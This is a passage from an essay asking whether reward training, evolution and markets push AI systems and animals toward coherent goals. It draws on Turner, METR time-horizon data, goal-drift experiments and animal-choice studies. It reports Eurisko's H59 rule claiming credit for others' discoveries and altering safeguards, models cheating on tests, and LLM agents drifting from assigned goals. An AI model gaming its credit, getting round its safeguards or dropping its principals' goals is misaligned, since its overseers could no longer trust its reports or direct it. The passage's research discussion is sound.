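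Another rule might post the message "kettle full" without filling the kettle. Holland calls such a rule a parasite. It gives up its bid in order to act, but the boiling rule also checks the kettle and doesn't fire because it is empty. The parasite gets nothing back, so it gradually loses strength. This works because the boiling rule has a condition that depends on the world as well as one that depends on the message.

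Credit moves back only one link each time the program runs through the chain, so a rule that acts ten steps before the reward gets its share only after about ten repetitions. Holland's remedy is a general rule that stays active for as long as a plan lasts. His example is a plan for going home, which may involve different errands and a different parking place every day. A "going home" rule that is active from the first step to the last shares in the final reward, and it passes credit to the rule that started the plan the next time that rule acts. Credit assignment then favours a part of the program that keeps track of what the whole plan is for. Mehta and colleagues saw their model learn to do much the same thing.

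A useless middleman in Holland's scheme can survive indefinitely if it pays out exactly what it takes in. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, has stricter rules. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a version in which small programs called agents bid in a series of auctions. The highest bidder owns the world until the next auction. It pays its bid to the previous owner, takes an action, keeps any reward and receives the next owner's bid. These payments only transfer money between agents, and new money comes only from outside rewards. Earlier versions also charged each agent a small tax and removed agents that ran out of money.

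This could discourage a detour. Suppose each agent has to keep 0.01 from every deal to cover its tax. An agent that steps straight from X to the goal can bid up to 0.99. The detour needs four agents in a row, so the first of them can bid only 0.96 and loses the auction. A penalty of 0.01 per step gave the same two numbers. According to Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using an agent, which makes it closely related to the value that temporal-difference learning estimates.

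The method worked well on some puzzles. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2001) started with random computer code and ended with an economy that could solve nearly all random block-stacking problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods could handle stacks of at most eight blocks. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

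Eurisko, an earlier program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, shows what can happen without such rules. It gave each rule of thumb a rating called its Worth. One that the program had invented, H59, soon rose almost to the maximum rating of 999. Lenat (1983) recalls in *EURISKO* that he couldn't at first see why it was so good. Whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where they couldn't change it. In Baum's economy, H59 would have had to buy the right to act, and would have run out of money unless the next owner paid at least as much for the state it left behind.

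Similar economies now use language models. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model different prompts, so that some planned, some carried out steps and some checked results. On the mathematics problems, each agent could write only about 128 tokens at a time. The agents bid for turns, each winner paid the one before it, and the last to act collected the reward. Qi and colleagues replaced bankrupt agents and created variants of rich ones. In the best run, the share of problems solved rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with a reported 51.9% for the same model working alone without these restrictions. But the average across runs was 43.9%, below the single model's score. Raising the agents' rent or changing the size of the rewards lowered the average to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

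So an economy can turn parts with narrow abilities into a sequence of steps that fit together, if the payment rules are right. But none of these systems is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and they give no evidence that such a network contains a market. Gradient descent shares credit among parts by calculating, for each weight, how a small change would affect the probability of the actions taken. A weight with no effect on those probabilities gets a slope of zero, so H59's trick has no direct equivalent there. Although the network has no information about which *actions* deserved the reward, training can therefore identify very precisely which weights produced them.

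### What reward builds

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward changes a program's habits without making reward its goal. A program that did want reward would have one obvious goal for its behaviour to cohere around. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever made the robot do that, such as a tendency to grab rubbish that comes into view. The button played no part in the robot's decisions, so training doesn't strengthen any tendency to pursue it.

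A reward optimiser, in Turner's sense, reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He denies that selecting for high reward is enough to produce one. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans don't aim at that above everything else. Selection for reward can also favour several things at once. If a program gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

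If a program can't get the reward without steps that fit together, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for coherent plans. But a bundle of separate habits could produce such plans as well as a single aim could, which weakens the argument about coherence.

Turner also doubts that results about optimal learning apply to real programs. The guarantee that value estimates become correct assumes that the program tries every possible action. In the example, the program learns what the circle is worth only by going through Y and Z. A real-world program that did this for every action would soon destroy itself, so many values will stay unlearned.

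*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an internet discussion of Turner's essay, includes a reply that answers him with a game in which only the left of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and if someone secretly swaps the levers after training, it keeps pulling the left one forever. A second network can see its past rewards and is trained on a version where the levers swap from time to time. After training, when its weights are fixed, it responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changing to the other. Both networks were trained by the same simple method, but the second learned to track reward.

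The example shows that the training method alone doesn't determine what a trained program pursues. The second network also meets part of the definition of goal-directedness, because it reaches the same result after its circumstances change. The example doesn't pass Turner's test, since getting the reward and doing the task are the same thing in this game. According to the reply, a one-line rule that switches levers after enough failures could also replace the network, so the behaviour needn't involve any inner search.

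Other participants mention systems designed to aim at reward. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games, looks ahead through possible moves and prefers those with the best estimated chance of winning. Turner had limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly. In 2022 he also thought that a program would learn other habits long before it had any idea of reward. He is now less confident of this, because a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek it from the beginning. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce programs that care mainly about the reward signal.

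Turner's essay includes a qualification that matters because developers train programs on many kinds of task. If a program learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, training strengthens each specialised habit only on its own kind of task, but it would strengthen a general interest in reward on all of them. A general skill of coherence would have the same advantage over specialised habits. Turner adds that an interest in reward is only one possible cause of the rewarded behaviour, and selection favours the others equally.

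### Conflicts between tasks

Training usually computes reward separately for each episode. If Rᵢ is the return on task i, the training process tries to raise

E[R₁] + E[R₂] + E[R₃] + …

and each term depends only on what the program does in that task. Nothing in the sum measures whether the choices in one task fit the choices in another.

Suppose a shop uses a model to make the apple trader's three exchanges. If each exchange is a separate episode, and the grader checks only that the shop got what it asked for, all three earn full reward even though the shop loses an apple each time the model completes the cycle. If the developer put the three exchanges into one episode and rewarded the number of apples at the end, training would discourage the loss. The boundaries of an episode therefore limit how much reward alone can encourage coherence.

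Developers often want a model to pursue different aims in different tasks. One user asks for a speech in favour of a new road, and the next asks for a speech against it. A model that gets full marks on both has learned to take up an aim when a task begins and drop it when the task ends. The model uses the same weights for every task, so a habit that training strengthens in one can appear in another, including bad habits such as cheating on tests. But the total reward across tasks includes no penalty for conflict itself between the model's aims.

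A newer family of methods does compare a model's answers to different questions. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, set out to explain why language models can become more accurate with no outside feedback, for example by debating with copies of themselves or by training on their own answers. They argue that several such methods all raise one quantity, which they call coherence. For a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, each to a different question, it is

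log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P is the probability that the model gives an answer when it has the earlier ones in front of it. A set scores highly if each answer is easy to predict from the rest. This isn't quite any of the three kinds of coherence defined at the start. It measures how well answers to different questions support one another, and it applies most naturally to beliefs.

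Suppose we ask a model whether 91 is prime and whether 7 divides 91. It gives "not prime" a 60% chance and, after that answer, gives "7 divides it" a 90% chance, so the pair has a probability of 0.54. The pair "prime" and "7 doesn't divide it" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the contradictory pair "prime" and "7 divides it" has 0.04. The most probable pair is also the true one, since 91 is 7 times 13. But if the model had started with a 60% chance for "prime", the same calculation would have favoured the false pair. Making a model's answers agree can use its right answers to correct its wrong ones, but it can also spread its errors.

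Checking every possible set of answers would take too long, so Qiu and colleagues use local corrections. Their procedure picks one question, draws a new answer given the current answers to the others, and repeats. They prove that under mild conditions this settles on highly coherent sets of answers. They also prove that, among methods that penalise complicated sets of answers, theirs has the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when it starts from a pretrained model. They assume that the order of the examples makes no difference, which is only roughly true of real networks, and they describe their experiments as preliminary.

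A cruder method would reward a model whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts at the same question. If the model gives the same wrong answer seven times out of ten, this reward would push it toward giving that answer every time, making it more consistent but less accurate.

Qiu and colleagues' definition allows any kind of behaviour, so their measure could also cover choices, and it might then catch conflicts between tasks that separate rewards miss. Even so, a high score wouldn't rule out a money pump, since a café customer who always makes the same three swaps is very easy to predict. Whether the procedure would break the cycle depends on which pattern of choices the pretrained model assigns a higher probability, and the model learned those probabilities from people's writing.

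## Do longer tasks press harder for coherence?

Training discourages the apple trader's overall loss if the three exchanges are graded together as one episode, but not if each is graded separately. Any longer task has some of this effect, because more of a program's choices have to fit together to earn the reward. A longer task also gives the program more chances to make a mistake.

### How errors build up

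If a program has a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, it completes n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise be fatal, the chance of a fatal error falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ.

| Steps | Success without repairs | Success with nine errors in ten repaired |
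|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A program that repairs nine out of ten of its errors is as likely to complete a task as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. A reward for the final result treats the two the same, so long tasks select for recovery as well as accuracy. Repairing nine out of ten errors raises the success rate by only 9 percentage points on the 10-step task, but by 54 on the 100-step task.

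A task can also be too long to exert much pressure. A program that makes an error on 1% of steps and can't repair it finishes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so training would almost never find a success to reinforce. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees used a threshold of one success in 128 attempts, which for this program would exclude tasks of more than about 480 steps. Unless the developer gives credit for partial success, longer tasks select for recovery mainly in programs that can already finish them sometimes.

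Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this arithmetic round to find how long a task a program can manage. If it gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, its chance of success falls to s after about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. With p at 99%, the chance falls to one half after 69 steps. With p at 99.9%, it takes 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy makes the manageable task ten times longer. Rapid growth in the length of tasks that models complete could therefore come from small gains at each step, without any improvement in how well they plan or how firmly they hold to a goal.

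### Recovery and wanting

Some problems can be fixed by rechecking the last step, as when someone adds up a column of figures again. Fixing others requires knowing what the steps were for. A driver who finds a road closed, for example, needs to remember the destination to find another route.

Soares claims that ability at long tasks correlates with wanting, in a behaviourist sense that amounts to goal-directedness. His reasoning is roughly that a long real-world project brings surprises, and nobody can write down a response to every combination of them beforehand. With only 20 possible surprises, each of which might or might not happen, a complete plan would need about a million branches. Whatever carries out the project has to work out responses along the way, and it would seldom reach its original target if each surprise sent it after a new one. Soares adds that the target need not be the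 one developers trained for.

The critics reply that a system can plan for a result without wanting it, and this reply applies even to projects that last for months. A manager could supply the aim and ask a model every morning what to do next, given what went wrong the day before. Language models already work like this when they find ways around obstacles to a goal given in a prompt. One of Soares's defenders answered that such a system still wants things, but in a way that people can see and control.

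The two sides disagree more about what counts as wanting than about the pressure toward coherence. For a long project to succeed, the manager and the model together must keep working toward one result, whether or not the model has its own goal.

The effect of longer tasks also depends on how developers grade the work. One commenter imagined a six-month project in which people rate each hour of a model's work by how much it seems likely to help. This training would favour work that looks promising to the raters, and the model might never pursue the result six months away. The commenter was unsure how much this would reduce performance. If the reduction were small, a developer could get long projects done without selecting for aims that last as long as the projects.

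### How long a task models can complete

In the 2021 conversations, Ngo imagined a capable agent that loses coherence after a week. If developers can build such an agent, an AI can be highly capable without having lasting goals. The closest measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times experts on many of the tasks, estimates how long the others would take, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to these times.

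METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR published a new version with longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

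The earlier set of tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Longer tasks have not removed the difficulty. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

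The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

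A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and AI agents usually finish several times faster, so a horizon of a working week doesn't mean that a model stays coherent for a week. Each attempt also ends with its task, so METR doesn't learn whether the model would have kept the same aim afterwards. The agent Ngo describes remains possible if he means a week of running time. If he means a week's worth of human work, the latest models seem to have reached that on at least some tasks, though a 50% horizon still means failing half the time on tasks of that length.

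METR tries to choose tasks whose parts depend on one another. It wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Succeeding at such a task requires plan coherence, because later steps have to take account of earlier ones.

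There is also some evidence that recovery from mistakes contributed to the growth in horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

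These gains may depend on tasks that make mistakes easy to notice. A programmer whose test fails knows something is wrong, but a researcher who chose an unpromising question may not find out for a year. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

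*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives another reason for caution. It reports that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success in the company's own work grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than benchmarks, so it may require kinds of recovery that benchmark tasks seldom test.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

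On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. If the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would have been

289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes

The measured 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is less than a third of that. A constant error rate that gave 80% success at 27 minutes would give only 9% at 289 minutes, where METR's curve gives 50%. Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict from its 50% horizon, and its success rate fell more slowly as tasks grew longer.

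A constant ability to repair errors would not produce the slow fall. If a model repaired nine errors in ten, its rate of uncorrected errors would be a tenth as high at every step, so its 80% horizon would still be about a third of its 50% horizon. Recovery would explain the slow fall only if the risk of failure fell during a task, perhaps because a model that has found a sound approach has fewer ways to go wrong.

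Differences between tasks could also produce the gap. For example, a model might always complete the familiar half of its tasks, while its success on the other half drops from 60% on short tasks to zero on long ones. Its overall success would then fall from 80% to 50% and stay there, however long the tasks became. The familiar tasks would make up more of the successes, but no attempt would become less likely to fail as it went on.

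METR's data contain differences of this sort. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes attempted tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore seem to come from particular tasks that the model can't do, rather than from random slips. A model can fail such a task because it lacks some knowledge, even if its steps fit together well. Its horizon can also grow because it learns more skills, with no change in its coherence.

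The size of the gap is uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original tasks ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its 80% horizon a lot. For the same reason, raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

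### Misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues directly tested the assumption that the error rate is constant. They gave models a list that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each round, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, any errors came from execution.

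In the main experiment, the models answered without first reasoning in writing. Nearly all of them were almost perfectly accurate in the first round, but their accuracy fell as the rounds went on. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 rounds without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, it would have had to be about 4.5% per round from the start to produce that result.

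To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones with a chosen share of errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect in round 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but did worse as the share of wrong answers rose. This makes sense for a network that has learned to predict text, because text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. Being good at continuing text can therefore make a network bad at recovering from earlier errors.

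Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy in round 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models more concerned with succeeding at the task than with continuing the text. If so, that would be evidence that reward strengthens recovery. But they also note that the models' written reasoning doesn't refer back to their earlier answers. This could also explain the result, since removing the earlier rounds helped the other models too. The experiment also counts a round as correct if the model properly updates a wrong total, so it shows that some models resist being misled by past errors, but not that they go back and repair them.

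In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single round and looked for the most words a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If each model's error rate was constant, they made errors in about 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.19% of additions, respectively. These small differences let GPT-5 add 18 times as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR would not count this as a long task, since several people could each add part of the list.

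### Keeping an assigned goal

Nothing in a list of numbers draws a model towards a different aim. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep their goal when something does. Four models each managed a fictional firm's investments over a series of simulated quarters. The instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the model invested in, and the researchers arranged the choices so that no company served both aims.

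In one version, over 30 quarters, the model received news articles and emails from colleagues that favored the other aim, but none explicitly instructed it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured drift as how much pressure reduced the share of the budget that the model invested in the right companies. A model that invested 80% in them without pressure and 60% under pressure had a drift of 0.2.

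When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than the two smaller ones. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. This strong dependence on a few words in the prompt fits the view that a capable model can get its goal from outside itself.

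In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, notice when the firm's assets had passed a certain value, and then go back to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs. Even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, it only occasionally failed to sell shares left over from the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

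The models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, so length alone was not the main cause of the drift. When they instead replaced the models' earlier responses with random text, longer records led to more drift. The models seemed to copy whatever pattern of behaviour the record contained, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect with wrong totals instead of an abandoned aim.

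*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. With a strongly worded goal, all of them showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The models then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted during its own 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason in writing continued to drift. Models that reason in writing resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

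When models took over after a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal but did not act on it coherently. They invested new money to suit the goal but kept the old shares, which worked against the new investments, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. In a second simulation, where models decided the order in which hospital patients saw a doctor, Menon and colleagues found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

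Neither experiment compared the same model before and after training on longer tasks, and developers had changed many other things about the newer models, so their better results don't establish that the longer tasks caused the improvement. The results do show why long tasks could select for keeping a goal, because models that went back to their instructions succeeded where models that copied a bad record failed.

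A model can persist with a goal without having this ability. Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason in writing consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have been copying the record, which would also explain why Qwen3-235B had carried on GPT-4o mini's mistakes, but an observer who saw only their trades might have concluded that they held their goal firmly.

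## Has selection made animals and markets coherent?

Developers have trained language models on long tasks for only a few years, but evolution has selected animals for hundreds of millions of years, and markets have moved money from worse investors to better ones for centuries. If selecting for success tends to produce coherence, both animals and markets should show it.

### Replicators with random reflexes

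*Agency and Coherence*, a short and openly speculative essay, gives a simple model of how this could happen. The model has a population of replicators, which copy themselves and have reflexes that turn one situation into another. The reflexes are random at first, so many replicators undo their own work.

Suppose each replicator starts in a den and eats if it reaches a berry bush. The only other place is a stream. One randomly set reflex takes it from the den to either the stream or the bush, and another takes it from the stream to either the den or the bush. Half of the replicators will go straight to the bush and a quarter will get there via the stream. The remaining quarter will walk back and forth between den and stream until they starve. The next generation will have none that walk back and forth and, if walking uses energy, fewer that go via the stream. Selection has favoured plan coherence,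 but only because the steps lead to food. A replicator whose reflexes took it efficiently away from the bush would starve too.

Once coherent replicators exist, the pressure toward coherence increases. In lifeless surroundings, an incoherent replicator loses out only when it happens to meet a situation it handles badly. A rival can create that situation on purpose, as the other party to a money pump does. Grace mentioned this competition between agents.

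A commenter on the essay objected that coherence can slow an agent down. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake and takes one unit of time per step, while another takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The commenter calculated that the careless agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps. This makes sense if the two are racing and a single mistake loses the race. The careless agent then wins whenever it makes no mistakes, and its chance of making none in 68 steps is 0.99⁶⁸, or 50.5%. At 69 steps the chance falls just below half.

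The careful agent does better if the agents aren't racing. In a ten-step task, the careless agent succeeds 90.4% of the time and takes 9.9 units of time per attempt, so it completes 0.0914 tasks per unit of time. The careful agent completes 0.1. Small savings in time therefore favour carelessness mainly when the first to finish takes everything. The commenter also pointed out that rivals who exploit mistakes would change the calculation, but such rivals have to evolve first.

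### Animals that prefer in circles

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximises anything. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics, while many biologists in other areas still treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, roughly their success in leaving descendants. But even an animal that maximises its fitness perfectly can have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

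Suppose a shorebird comes across two of the following animals at once, and finds nothing else to eat that morning:

| Prey | Energy | Time to eat | If the bird eats the other animal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 4 | 1 minute | It darts away at once |
| Worm | 6 | 1 minute | It burrows out of reach after 2 minutes |
| Crab | 5 | 3 minutes | It runs off at once |

If the bird finds a shrimp and a worm, it should take the shrimp first, because the worm will still be there a minute later and the bird will get 10 units instead of 6. If it finds a worm and a crab, it should take the worm, because it can't have both and the worm is worth more. For the same reason, it should take a crab over a shrimp. The bird therefore chooses shrimp over worm, worm over crab and crab over shrimp, and each choice gets it as much energy as possible.

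This example is invented, but it works the way McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) describe in *Natural selection can favor 'irrational' behavior*. They studied a forager that maximises its long-term rate of energy gain. Its choices can form a cycle if its current options help predict the ones it will have soon and some options take longer to handle than others. According to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, this happens only for particular food values and particular probabilities of foods appearing or vanishing.

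*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) had reached the same result in a different way. An option can affect an animal's choice without being chosen, because the animal can fall back on it if its luck is bad. For example, a bird can risk trying an unreliable feeding place if there is a dependable one nearby, but the same gamble might kill it if there isn't.

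Huneman and Martens (2017) argue in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* that many such cases break no axiom once we describe the options properly. The shorebird is choosing among whole meals worth 10, 6, 5 and 4 units, and it always picks the largest one available. The cycle disappears when we change what counts as an outcome, as it does for Grace's traveller to Paris. Selection acts on something closer to the whole meal, so it can produce an animal that chooses coherently among meals but looks incoherent to a researcher who records only the first bite.

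Such an animal can still do badly in a new setting. If a bird kept taking shrimp before worms and a researcher always removed the prey it didn't choose, the bird would get 4 units each time instead of 6. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that selection acts on how well a rule performs overall, so a rule that works where it evolved may fail in the laboratory. Experiments can also make animals appear inconsistent. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004) reports Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik's suggestion that some experiments put animals into different physiological states without the researchers realising. A hungry animal and a full one may reasonably make different choices.

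### An experiment with worms

Some cycles are harder to explain away. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) tested how microscopic worms chose between 28 options, which were seven attractive chemicals at various doses and one plain liquid. The researchers put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with a different option on either side, and counted where they went. They tested all 378 pairs. In more than 85% of cases, the worms preferred the option that had attracted them more strongly in tests against the plain liquid, so most of their choices fitted a single ranking.

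But at certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce a cycle like this even if each member is consistent. If a third of the worms rank three chemicals A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To rule this out, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, so these worms did not simply have a different fixed ranking.

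The cause was in the worms' senses. A moderate amount of diacetyl in the background made trimethylthiazole repel the worms instead of attracting them, but trimethylthiazole in the background did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. Iwanir and colleagues traced the effect to particular sensory neurons. Full cycles were rare. They occurred in 3% of the 243 sets of three chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, though this figure depends a good deal on which chemicals they chose.

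Worms of the same species did better when choosing between foods. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, offered single worms two kinds of edible bacteria in varying proportions and measured how much of each they ate. The researchers then applied a test that economists use on shoppers. Suppose a shopper with $8 to spend buys three oranges and two apples when oranges cost $2 and apples $1, but two oranges and three apples when the prices are reversed. She fails the test: each time, she could have bought the other basket for $7, so no utility function that values more fruit explains both purchases. The worms passed, so their choices were consistent with maximising some utility function, even though a worm has only 302 neurons.

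Katzen and colleagues' result is consistent with the earlier one. With only two goods, choices can form a longer cycle only if some pair of them conflicts directly. A test with two foods therefore could not have found a cycle like the one among the three chemicals, in which no two choices conflict directly. The foods also affect how fast a worm grows, and worms learn to prefer better ones by eating them, whereas their responses to the chemicals are innate. Evolution may have left the cycle in place because worms seldom meet those three chemicals at those doses, or because meeting them does little harm.

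Other species also give mixed results. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies ranked females of different genetic lines in a consistent order, and that their choices helped them have more offspring. But Huneman and Martens describe hummingbirds that preferred the flower with less variable nectar when offered two flowers, and the one with intermediate variability when offered three. This evidence suggests that evolution has made animals' preferences fairly coherent, but not completely so.

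### When an organism counts as having one goal

Consistent choices about food or mates don't show that everything an organism does serves a common goal. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that we can usefully treat an evolved organism as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose. Its traits must contribute to a single overall goal, such as survival and reproduction, and not work against one another.

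The parts of most bodies come close to sharing a common goal, because most genes reach the next generation only if the whole body reproduces, and each copy has an even chance of being in any sperm or egg. Some genes have better than even odds. For example, some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that disables any sperm lacking it, so it can reach more than 90% of their young, although it makes the mice less fertile. Selection favours this DNA even though it harms the mouse. As a result, the mouse's parts lack a common goal, although selection shaped all of them.

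Selection can also fail to give every organism the best available trait. Huneman and Martens mention cases in which an animal does best with two different versions of a gene. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. When two people with one copy each have children, on average only half of the children will inherit exactly one copy, however strongly selection favours it.

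### A quarter of a million ways to forage

Experiments on animals show which strategies evolution kept, but others might have worked as well. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) looks for them by listing every program with up to five internal states. In the task, one of two feeding ports is more likely to give a reward, and from time to time their reward probabilities swap without warning. Each state of a program specifies which port to try, and the result determines the next state.

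The best possible strategy is Bayesian, meaning that it keeps a probability for which port is better and updates it correctly after every result. A small program can approximate this if its states run in order from confidence in one port to confidence in the other. The simplest example has two states. It stays with a port after a reward and switches after a failure. Ma and Hermundstad used this "win-stay, lose-go" program as their standard for good performance, and counted how many programs met it as they allowed more states:

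| Most states allowed | Programs | Good programs | Good programs with a Bayesian structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 129 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 | 26 |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 | 58 |

Among programs with two or three states, only Bayesian ones are good, but among those with up to five, 98.6% of the good ones have some other structure. This partly supports the argument from compression, since a strong pressure for small programs would favour the Bayesian design. However, a search that allows larger programs has far more non-Bayesian designs to find, and a large neural network can hold very large programs. Ma and Hermundstad also found that changing one state's port or one link between states could turn most good programs into another good program, so an evolutionary search could easily move among them.

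The best program with five states earned a reward on 30.4% of tries, or 96% of the Bayesian optimum of 31.6%. But choosing ports at random earns 25%, so the best program achieved 82% of the possible improvement over random choice, while win-stay, lose-go achieved only 42%. Continued selection on these differences could still eliminate most of the 4,230 programs. About a third of the programs compared in the study also behaved much like Bayesian ones despite having a different structure. Ma and Hermundstad suggest that a strategy's weaknesses on one task might be offset by strengths on others, but they tested programs on only one task.

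### Traders with better beliefs

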